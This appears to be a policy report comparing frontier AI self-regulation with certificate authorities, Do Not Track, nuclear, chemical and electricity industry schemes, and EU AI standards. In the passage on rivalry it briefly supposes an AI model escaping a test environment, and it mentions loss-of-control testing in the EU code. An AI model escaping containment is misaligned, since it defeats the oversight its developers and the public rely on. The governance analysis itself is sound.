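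Website certification is the closest parallel on the internet to a frontier AI safety norm. Almost any trusted authority can issue a certificate for almost any site, so one careless authority endangers every site, as in the weakest-link case. Careful checks cost money, but the website owners who pay the authority mostly want a certificate quickly and cheaply. A false certificate harms people who may never have heard of the company that issued it.

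Certificate authorities and browser makers write the rules together in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association. Its baseline requirements include rules on how to check that an applicant controls a domain, when to revoke a certificate and how long a certificate may last. The forum can't punish anyone, but according to its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), browser makers' trust programmes adopted the requirements as a minimum condition for participation. An authority that breaks them can therefore lose its place on the browsers' lists, and certificates that browsers reject are almost worthless.

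Browser makers have removed certificate authorities from their trusted lists several times. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's domains that somebody used to intercept the Gmail traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July but did not disclose it. The break-in became public in late August, after an Iranian user reported a browser warning. The main browser makers removed DigiNotar within about two weeks, and it was bankrupt by the end of September.

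Detection had depended on luck, so engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency. Certificate authorities submit new certificates to public logs that anyone can search. The logs use cryptography to expose attempts to delete or alter an entry. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates without proof of logging. Domain owners can now search the logs for certificates they never requested.

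The logs soon revealed improper certificates from a much larger authority, Symantec. In 2015 Google found that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domains without Google's knowledge. In 2017 an outside researcher found more improper certificates in the logs, and Google eventually put the number of doubtful ones at 30,000 or more, which Symantec called exaggerated. Google and Mozilla decided to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business. The removal took until October 2018, because Symantec had issued a large share of all certificates in use and an abrupt cut-off would have broken many websites. Symantec's penalty was slower and softer than the smaller authority's, and developers of the most popular AI models could expect similar leniency.

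The Entrust case shows that browser makers will also act before anyone gets hurt. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established certificate authority. Google said Entrust had repeatedly broken the rules and failed to make promised improvements. Existing certificates kept working until they expired, so websites had time to move to another supplier. Mozilla and Apple also withdrew trust, and Entrust sold its public certificate business.

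### How the browsers got their way on certificate lifetimes

Removing an authority enforces an existing rule. The dispute over how long certificates should last shows who decides what the rules are.

A short lifetime limits the damage from a certificate that is wrong or has fallen into the wrong hands, and browsers can't rely on authorities to revoke bad certificates in time. But issuers resisted shorter lifetimes because website owners would have to replace certificates more often, which many did by hand in the past. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017) proposed a limit of 398 days. Three weeks later, members settled on 825 days in *Ballot 193* (2017).

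Google tried again in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). According to the supporting text, an authority could reuse its checks on a domain for 825 days and then issue a certificate for another 825, so a mistake could persist for four and a half years. All seven browser-side members voted yes. Among the issuers, 11 voted yes and 20 voted no. That was 35% support, short of the two-thirds the forum's rules require.

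In February 2020 Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject certificates issued from that September if they were valid for more than 398 days. Apple could do this without a vote. Because website owners want their sites to work in every major browser, Apple's decision effectively set the limit for the whole web. Other browser makers adopted the same limit, and the forum then wrote it into the baseline requirements.

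By April 2025 Apple could propose a much tighter limit through the forum itself. Members voted to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47 by March 2029, with 25 issuers in favour, none against and five abstaining. The limit is already down to 200 days, according to Hicks. At least six of the 20 issuers that voted no in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted yes this time.

The issuers may have learned that browser makers would impose the change anyway. Software that renews certificates automatically had also become common, which made complying easier, and browser makers had dropped some of the 2019 opponents, such as Camerfirma and TrustCor, for unrelated failings. So the vote is weak evidence that the forum can persuade reluctant members by argument.

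Strong gatekeepers can also make a norm too strict. TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate issuer, agreed that shorter lifetimes reduce risk but abstained because it thought cutting them from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. In its statement, which Helme reproduces, TWCA warned that websites unable to automate renewals might give up encryption. The owners of those websites, who will do most of the extra work, have no vote in the forum.

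### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a signal that a browser could send to tell websites that the user did not want to be tracked. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, set up a working group in 2011 to define it. The group included browser makers, advertisers, privacy campaigners and academics. In early 2012 the main self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry promised at a White House event that its members would honour the signal.

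The participants in the W3C's Do Not Track working group never agreed on what the signal required. Many advertisers wanted it to stop targeted advertisements but not data collection, while privacy advocates thought collection was the main problem. In 2012 Microsoft turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer, and advertisers said they would ignore it because a default setting did not express a user's choice. The Digital Advertising Alliance left the group in 2013. The W3C published a candidate specification in 2015 and closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had implemented the signal.

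The compliance condition explains most of this. Websites that honoured the signal lost advertising revenue, and those that ignored it were unlikely to be caught because users could not see what the websites' servers did with their data. No US federal law required compliance. US regulators can punish a company that breaks a public promise, so the safest course for most companies was to promise nothing. Luckie and colleagues describe a similar episode in which American internet providers helped write voluntary guidelines for combating networks of hijacked computers, then refused to say publicly whether they would follow them.

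The browser makers that took part in Do Not Track could have done more than ask websites not to track users. Safari and Firefox later did, by blocking the third-party cookies that advertisers use to follow people between websites. Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, promised in 2020 to remove these cookies from Chrome but later abandoned the plan. Its commercial interests supported strict treatment of Symantec but conflicted with strict treatment of advertisers.

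The idea did better once the law backed it. California requires businesses to treat a successor signal, Global Privacy Control, as a legal request to opt out of the sale of personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case brought by the state's attorney general, partly over its failure to honour the signal. The new signal is technically very similar to the old one, so the main difference is that businesses can now be penalised for ignoring it.

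### Who could play the browsers' part for frontier AI?

Web certificates provide the internet's best example of a burdensome norm that holds without a regulator, but its success depends on four conditions. Every day, issuers need browsers to trust their certificates, and browser makers control that trust. They can withdraw it with little harm to themselves, because websites can buy certificates elsewhere. They can see most breaches. For most browser makers, selling certificates is at most a small part of their business.

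A certificate issuer needs every major browser to accept its certificates, since few websites will buy one that fails in Safari. The strictest browser maker therefore sets the rule. AI developers need computing power, but they can get it from any supplier willing to sell it, so the most lenient supplier matters most. Suppose there are four gatekeepers, each with an independent 50% chance of refusing a rule-breaker. An issuer that needs all four has a 94% chance of being refused by at least one (1 − 0.5⁴), while a developer that needs only one has a 6% chance of being refused by all four (0.5⁴). The real gap is probably smaller, because gatekeepers influence one another and the largest developers need more capacity than one supplier can easily provide.

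| Possible gatekeeper | What it could withhold | What it can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Computing power to train and run models | How much computing a developer uses, but rarely what for | The largest ones build models themselves |
| Chip suppliers | Future chips | Orders and deliveries | They can't easily take back chips already sold |
| Large customers | Revenue | The product, plus whatever the contract requires | Little hold over models that a developer uses only in-house |
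| Insurers | Cover against lawsuits and accidents | What the applicant discloses | They can exclude AI risks instead of inspecting them |
| Governments | Market access and public contracts | Whatever the law obliges developers to hand over | Safety competes with economic and military aims |

Cloud providers look most like browser makers, but their conflicts of interest are much worse. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run the largest clouds, and all three develop AI models. Microsoft also has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. A cloud provider that cut off a developer for breaking a safety norm might be punishing its own investment or using the norm to hurt a competitor, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. Browser makers have a milder version of this problem. Google also runs a certificate authority, but certificates, unlike AI, are a trivial part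 of its business. Smaller cloud companies that don't build frontier models often depend on a few huge customers. In 2024, Microsoft provided 62% of the revenue of CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, and a supplier in that position would find it very hard to refuse its main buyer.

Further up the supply chain, control is more concentrated and conflicts of interest are smaller. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Neither develops frontier models, but both are far removed from what developers do. ASML cannot tell whether a laboratory skipped a safety test, and refusing to sell a machine would affect chip production only years later, for careful and careless developers alike.

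Large customers can often switch supplier, as browser makers could. A bank that buys access to a model over the internet can usually move to a rival's model without rebuilding everything. But this only helps if buyers make the norm a condition of the deal. Luckie and colleagues found no observable effect from grants in which the US National Science Foundation encouraged universities to consider filtering forged addresses and to test their networks. In each of the two years they examined, only two winners ran the test while preparing their applications. Buyers also care mainly about harm to themselves. A bank has good reason to demand that a model keep its data secure, but much less reason to pay for precautions against biological weapons.

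Insurers would have a motive to inspect developers if they expected to pay for accidents. Luckie and colleagues found two barriers to this approach for address filtering. Victims can rarely trace an attack to a particular network, and US law generally does not hold networks responsible for traffic that passes through them. Tracing harm to an AI model may be easier in some cases, such as when a model breaks into a system and leaves records. But losses from the worst outcomes could exceed what any insurer could pay. Insurers can also decline the risk, and in 2025 several asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies.

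A gatekeeper would also need something like the certificate logs, and could require developers to file a record of each safety test with an independent body before release. But the logs work because a domain's owner knows at once which certificates are false and has a strong reason to look. Nobody outside the laboratory knows what the result of a test for dangerous abilities should have been, so a public record would reveal a missing test more reliably than a weak one. A gatekeeper also can't undo every mistake. Browsers can stop trusting a certificate after it has been issued, but once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy.

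Governments come closest to the browsers' position. Most don't sell AI models, and they can demand information that no customer would get. A developer that wants to operate worldwide needs access to every large market, so one strict government can matter as much as Apple did. The EU's power to restrict a model's sale is the clearest existing example. That power is less useful against a developer that keeps its most dangerous model in-house or decides it can do without the European market.

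Governments are also open to pressure from their suppliers. Luckie and colleagues report an anecdote that a planned address filtering requirement for technology suppliers to US federal agencies was dropped at the very end of the process, after cloud providers objected that it was too hard. Many of those providers sell protection against the attacks that filtering would prevent.

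## Have hazardous industries policed themselves?

Several American industries with dangerous products have written and policed their own safety norms, with very different results. The nuclear operators' scheme was backed by a regulator that could close a plant, and it seems to have worked. The chemical manufacturers' scheme had no outside auditors and no real penalties for more than a decade, and its members polluted more than comparable non-members. Electricity companies relied on voluntary rules until Congress made the rules binding after a huge blackout in 2003.

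### The nuclear operators' private inspectorate

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to pass on such warnings, and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined.

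INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes staff on loan from other utilities, spends around two weeks watching how people run the plant. It presents its findings to the utility's senior executives, and INPO gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The public never sees the ratings, but the chief executives of the other utilities hear them at a closed meeting. Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought the embarrassment of a poor rating in front of peers was central to how INPO worked.

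Utilities also face financial pressure. Their mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums. Federal law also makes all reactor operators share any damages from an accident that exceed the plant's own insurance, so each utility has a financial interest in how the worst one behaves.

Peach Bottom, a plant with two working reactors in Pennsylvania, is a well-documented test of this pressure. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a letter to the board of its operator, Philadelphia Electric. The company forwarded the letter to the regulator with a covering letter by Austin (1988). INPO had found declining performance in December 1984. A year later it rated the plant 5, and Pate told the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". By the end of 1986 INPO had raised its concerns with senior management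 at least six times, in letters, formal meetings and a private visit. Pate described the management's attitude as defensive.

On 31 March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's investigators then heard allegations that almost every control room operator had slept or failed to pay attention at some point in the preceding months. One interviewee described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

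INPO had identified a management problem more than two years before the shutdown, but it had not discovered the sleeping operators, and it raised the plant's rating from 5 to 4 after a visit in October 1986. The operators presumably stayed awake while inspectors were present. Members of the routing-security scheme MANRS may have had a similar advantage when they tested their own networks.

The regulator's milder measures had failed too. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 over repeated operator errors, and in November its chairman privately told the chief executive that he was concerned. The shutdown did the company far more harm, because the reactors produced nothing for about two years. Even so, the company was slow to change. In September 1987 the NRC's chairman publicly rebuked its executives, and a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*The Nation*, 1987) that he had never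 heard the chairman give a stronger tongue-lashing. According to Pate, the chief operating officer said afterwards that the reaction was about as expected. In December INPO had to argue for access to the company's investigation files. Pate then bypassed the executives by writing to the board, and within months both the chief executive and the chief operating officer had left.

Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase King and Lenox (2000) repeat in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* when explaining why INPO did better than the chemical industry's programme. INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. At Peach Bottom, peer pressure moved the company's leadership only after the NRC had closed the plant, which suggests that INPO's link to the regulator matters a great deal.

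American reactors did become much safer. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, and by the early 2000s it usually had none in a year. INPO was not the only cause, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Researchers also have no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, two economists who study self-regulation, note that nearly all firms in concentrated industries tend to join such schemes at the same time, which makes the effect hard to isolate. INPO and the NRC also both missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the earlier valve had stuck. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining.

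### Responsible Care and the companies it attracted

The chemical industry's programme also followed a disaster, the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Nash, who studies trade associations, observes that they have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust.

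The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s and required all its members to take part. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not set results that companies had to achieve. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association did not expel any members, although it could.

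Outsiders could learn little about whether companies followed the codes. The campaign group PIRG (1998) phoned 187 member plants to ask seven basic questions, and at 39% of the plants its callers could not reach anyone to answer them.

US law required factories to report their toxic emissions, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They used each plant's size and line of business to predict its emissions, then scored the plant by how many standard deviations its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They averaged these scores for each company.

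Members' scores improved slightly more slowly than non-members', by 0.045 standard deviations a year. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the estimated gap grew to 0.070 but was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The difference is clearer in the raw emissions. After 1990, non-members' yearly cuts were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' were only about 2 points larger. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members improve by drawing attention to them, but acknowledge that members may also have reported their emissions more carefully.

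King and Lenox found that companies with higher emissions than predicted were more likely to be members. This could be adverse selection. If a scheme can't exclude poor performers and outsiders can't tell members apart, poor performers gain the most from joining, because the label makes them look the same as careful companies. But dirtier companies may also have joined because they had more to learn. In 2003 Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes and found that firms that polluted more tended to join, except in a programme that had shown it was willing to expel members.

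Adverse selection concerns which companies join, but membership may also change how a company behaves. A company may make less effort once the label protects it from criticism, which economists call moral hazard. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the two by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, a company might join Responsible Care partly because its New Jersey plant faces strict regulation. Its Louisiana plant is then in the programme too, although nothing about that plant led to the decision. Comparing many such plants with similar non-member plants gives an estimate of the effect of membership itself.

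They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out roughly three and a half years of progress. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another in the same company, which may not be quite true. The size of the effect is also uncertain. A working-paper version found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and only some versions of its analysis showed an increase, of 7–9%. But neither this research nor King and Lenox's found any sign that the programme reduced members' pollution.

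The results for accidents were much better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a drop of 69%. A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The compliance condition helps explain why accidents and pollution might differ. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so the company gains a lot by preventing one, whereas most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on other people.

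Even the accident benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014) finds no significant advantage for members between 1995 and 2010. Either the programme's effect faded or the rest of the industry caught up.

### Did outside auditors help?

The association responded to its critics in 2002 by deciding to require audits by independent firms, and members had to complete the first round between 2005 and the end of 2007. The researcher Andrew King, one of the programme's main critics, welcomed the change. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that newer research seemed to show a positive effect.

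Later studies that tested the audits directly found no such effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after the audits began with the change at non-member plants and found no statistically discernible difference. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

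One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a management system, such as a procedure for setting and reviewing pollution targets, but did not require any particular level of emissions. Laws and regulations also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, so there was less for the audits to add. The audited companies also hired the auditors, and in an experiment in India this arrangement led auditors to report pollution less honestly.

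The evidence on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is more encouraging. Any organisation can seek a certificate, and an outside auditor checks that its management system meets the standard. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that needed air pollution permits and reported that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. In a companion paper covering nearly 3,700 facilities, they found that certification also improved compliance with clean air law.

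Other studies of ISO 14001 are less favourable. The draft by Vidovic and colleagues cites a 2005 study in which certification was not associated with lower emissions, and another in which facilities that adopted the standard early had lower emissions than others. If early adopters were already well run, part of the apparent benefit of certification comes from which facilities chose it. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this statistically, but this depends on finding a factor that affects certification and does not otherwise affect pollution.

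ISO 14001 seems to have reduced pollution, but Responsible Care does not, even though its audits closely followed the ISO 14001 model. One possible explanation is that companies choose which facilities to certify under ISO 14001 and tend to pick those that can meet the standard, whereas the chemical association required an audit of every Responsible Care member, including those that had joined mainly for the label. If so, audits are better at identifying companies that already take care than at changing those that don't.

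### Electricity: from voluntary rules to fines

North America's electricity grid connects thousands of power stations, and a failure in one company's area can spread to its neighbours within minutes. After a blackout in 1965 cut off about 30 million people, the industry founded a council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write operating rules. For example, a company that loses a major power line must return its part of the grid to a safe state within a fixed time. For decades NERC had almost no way to punish a company that broke the rules.

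This was less of a problem while most utilities were local monopolies. State regulators let them recover the cost of reliability from their customers, and engineers at neighbouring companies helped one another. In the 1990s the government opened wholesale electricity markets to competition, and companies began to treat reliability as a cost that their rivals might avoid. In 1997 an expert panel set up by NERC itself concluded that voluntary compliance would no longer be enough and called for mandatory rules, which Congress passed eight years later.

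On 14 August 2003, power lines belonging to FirstEnergy, the Ohio company that also owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant with the corroded lid, sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. Its alarm software had failed without its operators noticing. Within hours, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Government investigators found that FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's rules, but NERC could not fine it.

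The Energy Policy Act of 2005 allowed the federal energy regulator to choose one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards for the power grid, and it chose NERC. The first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout the previous year. The electricity industry still drafts the standards and votes on them. The regulator can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to address a topic, but it can't write the text itself. Stockbrokers in the United States have a similar arrangement with their self-regulator, FINRA.

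As with nuclear power, nearly every company came under the new regime at once, so it is hard to measure how much the fines improved reliability. Two later freezes in Texas offer a rough comparison. In February 2011, cold weather froze equipment at power stations there. NERC and the federal regulator recommended better protection against cold, and NERC published voluntary guidance. In February 2021, a harsher freeze disabled many power stations, millions of people lost power and more than 200 died. NERC's first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023. The 2021 storm was exceptional, and the Texas market gave generators little reward for preparing. But NERC had binding rules on other matters throughout those ten years, and it left cold protection voluntary even after a clear warning.

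### How similar is frontier AI?

The table compares these cases with frontier AI in late 2026.

| | Number of firms | Shared reputation | Rivalry | What others can see | Sanctions | State backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators (INPO) | A few dozen, all of them members | Very strong | Low, at least until the late 1990s | Peers see a lot, the public little | Embarrassment, higher premiums, disclosure to the regulator | Regulator can close plants |
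| Chemicals (Responsible Care before 2005) | 130–160 members among about 1,500 firms | Strong | Substantial | Emissions, but not whether firms follow the codes | Expulsion, never used | Environmental law, but no link to the codes |
| Electricity (NERC before 2007) | Hundreds | Moderate | Low, then rising from the 1990s | Blackouts, but few near misses | Almost none | Little |
| Electricity (NERC since 2007) | More than 1,000 | Moderate | Substantial | Audits and compulsory reports | Fines | Regulator approves and can enforce the rules |
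| Frontier AI | About ten near the front | Partial | Intense | Released products, but little of what happens in-house | None from peers so far | Binding in the EU, mostly voluntary in the US |

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power most in its small number of companies and the scale of the possible harm. Both similarities are encouraging, since a few companies can watch one another more easily than many can, and a disaster at one would probably bring stricter rules for all of them. But AI companies can set themselves apart more easily than utilities could. A developer with a reputation for caution might win customers after a rival's accident, so it has less reason to help that rival avoid one.

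A shared reputation is also an imperfect substitute for shared danger as a motive for self-regulation. King and Lenox contrast chemical companies with fishermen, who suffer directly if they overfish. Chemical companies suffered mainly from bad public opinion, which a trade association can improve without reducing pollution. An AI association could likewise improve the industry's reputation without making it safer, especially where hazards have not yet caused visible harm.

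Rivalry is the most obvious difference. In INPO's early years, utilities rarely competed for customers and regulators generally let them charge enough to cover their costs, so a utility didn't lose business by telling the others about a faulty valve. An AI developer that explains how its model escaped a test environment may reveal how the model works, how capable it is and what the company plans to release next. Peer inspection would be even harder. INPO can put another utility's engineer in a control room, but no leading AI laboratory is likely to let a competitor's engineers read its code and internal messages. An AI version would need inspectors who don't work for developers.

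However, competition doesn't always undermine safety. From the late 1990s, nearly half of America's reactors moved into competitive electricity markets, and their safety records did not noticeably worsen. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut, and a badly run one shuts down more often, so many of the habits that make a plant safe also make it profitable. But an AI developer that delays a model for six months might lose its place in the market to a competitor, which doesn't happen to a reactor owner when other plants keep running during its repairs.

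The chemical industry's mixed record fits the idea that norms are most likely to survive this kind of rivalry when they also protect the developer. Norms on good security do this, much as rules on explosions also protect chemical companies. Norms against helping someone build a biological weapon are more like the rules on emissions, which mainly protect other people.

Nuclear inspectors also know roughly what a well-run plant looks like. They can count unplanned shutdowns and compare small failures across dozens of similar reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, which Mengesha contrasts with the unclear boundaries of AI harms. Mengesha also finds that developers' safety policies treat each type of hazard separately and include no agreed response to one that spreads between areas, such as a cyberattack that disables a biology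 laboratory's safety systems. An industry institute for AI would have to develop much of this knowledge before it could rate developers.

No nuclear utility could realistically stay out of INPO, partly because it needed the insurance. But a careless AI developer, the kind of company a scheme most needs to control, can ignore an industry scheme, or join one with weak checks and use the label to reassure customers. The remedy in the chemical and electricity cases was to add audits or fines, and only fines directly penalised companies for breaking the rules.

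King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who can see what companies do and have no stake in the industry. The European Commission's AI Office could take on this role in the EU. In the United States, if a developer ignored its peers for two years, as Philadelphia Electric did, no federal regulator would have the NRC's power to shut it down.

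## Can formal standards bodies keep up with frontier AI?

The EU's procedure for linking laws and standards works only if the standards arrive in time. Most AI standards are late, and the EU has not yet requested any for frontier models. Formal bodies can probably keep up with practices that change slowly, such as how to report an incident. They are too slow for tests of dangerous abilities, because the models and the tests change faster than a committee can approve a standard.

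### How ISO and CEN-CENELEC write a standard

An ISO/IEC standard usually starts with a proposal from a national standards body, such as the British Standards Institution. The joint subcommittee SC 42 normally takes AI proposals through the following stages.

| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Member countries vote on whether to start. Two-thirds of the votes must be in favour, and several countries must offer experts | 12 weeks |
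| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | Several months to more than a year |
| Committee | The subcommittee's members comment on the draft and vote, sometimes more than once | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry | All ISO and IEC member countries can vote and comment. The draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it | 12 weeks, plus up to 8 for translation |
| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text | 8 weeks |
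| Publication | Editors prepare and publish the standard | About 6 weeks |

Consensus in this process means that no important party maintains a reasoned objection. It does not mean that everyone agrees.

An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months from project approval to publication, according to Roberts and Ziosi in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* The four votes alone take at least 40 weeks. A committee can skip its own vote, and it can also skip the final vote if the enquiry vote leads to no technical changes. Skipping both cuts the minimum to 24 weeks. An outside organisation can sometimes submit a finished text straight to the enquiry vote. Roberts and Ziosi think even these faster routes are slow compared with AI development, and that the lighter scrutiny makes corporate capture easier.

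The European bodies CEN and CENELEC use a similar process, which typically takes about three years. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts a text, and national bodies collect comments in a 12-week public enquiry. An eight-week formal vote follows, in which larger countries' votes weigh more. Every member country then has to adopt the standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. If the standard supports an EU law, the European Commission also has to check the text and publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

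### What does a certificate prove?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known AI standard that companies can get a certificate for. It is a management-system standard, meaning that it governs how an organisation runs its processes to meet its quality objectives (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025, *Safety Frameworks and Standards*). A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

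A performance standard sets a level that the product itself must reach. Under the European standard for bicycle helmets, a laboratory puts a dummy head in the helmet and drops it onto a flat block at 5.42 metres per second. The head's deceleration must not exceed 250 times the acceleration of gravity. Anyone with the right equipment can repeat the test, and a helmet that lets the head reach 300 fails no matter how well its maker runs the factory.

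ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of the 250 limit. Each company decides how much risk to accept, so two certified developers could test the same model and reach opposite decisions about releasing it. The chemical industry's experience is a warning, because its auditors also checked management systems, and members' emissions did not measurably improve after the audits began.

Management standards have the advantage of lasting. A requirement to give a named executive responsibility for risk is as sensible for next year's model as for this year's. ISO reviews its standards every five years, which is often enough for that kind of requirement but much too slow for a test of what a model can do.

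### The AI Act's late standards

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for AI systems on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. The law sets general requirements for these systems, such as accuracy and human oversight. The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested to support a law.

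The incentive to follow a harmonised standard is the presumption of conformity. If a company that sells CV-sorting software follows a harmonised standard on accuracy, regulators must presume that the software meets the Act's accuracy requirement, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. A competitor can ignore the standard, but it then has to prove by its own methods that its software complies, so most companies will prefer to follow the standard.

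The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a revised one of August 2025. In October 2025 they allowed the AI committee to publish the most delayed standards straight after a successful enquiry, without a formal vote.

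In mid-2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the standards were still missing. It moved the rules for uses such as CV sorting from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and said Brussels had only gained time. By linking the Act's duties to the standards, the EU had in effect let a committee's delay postpone legal protection for the public by a year or more.

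The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management, which concerns how an organisation works. Standards on matters such as accuracy and cybersecurity were still in development. In November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

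None of these standards is specifically about frontier models. The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but according to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. If the Commission requested them in January 2027 and the first again took 41 months, it would arrive in June 2030. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because the committee spent its first year working from an unfinished law. But its first standard still came 27 months after the Act's publication in July 2024.

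### How the Code of Practice moved faster

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, long before any standard could be ready, so the Act provided for a code of practice to fill the gap. The AI Office invited companies, academics, civil society groups and others to take part, and about 1,000 people joined the opening meeting in September 2024. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. The chairs published three drafts for comment, then the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months late but just over nine months after they started.

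They could work this quickly because participants commented on the drafts but did not vote on them. The chairs decided which objections to accept, and no national delegation could block the result.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, roughly those that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. It contains ten commitments. A signatory must write a safety and security framework, test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also protect the model against misuse and theft, send the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market, and report serious incidents.

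According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the eighth commitment requires companies to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. The Commission published this guide, which includes a detailed checklist, 15 months after the code because the code's wording needed clarification. The chairs had saved time partly by leaving such details for later.

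They also let the companies set the most important number, the acceptable level of risk. Each signatory defines its own risk levels and acceptance criteria, and has to justify both to the AI Office. The safety chapter is therefore more like a demanding management standard than a helmet test.

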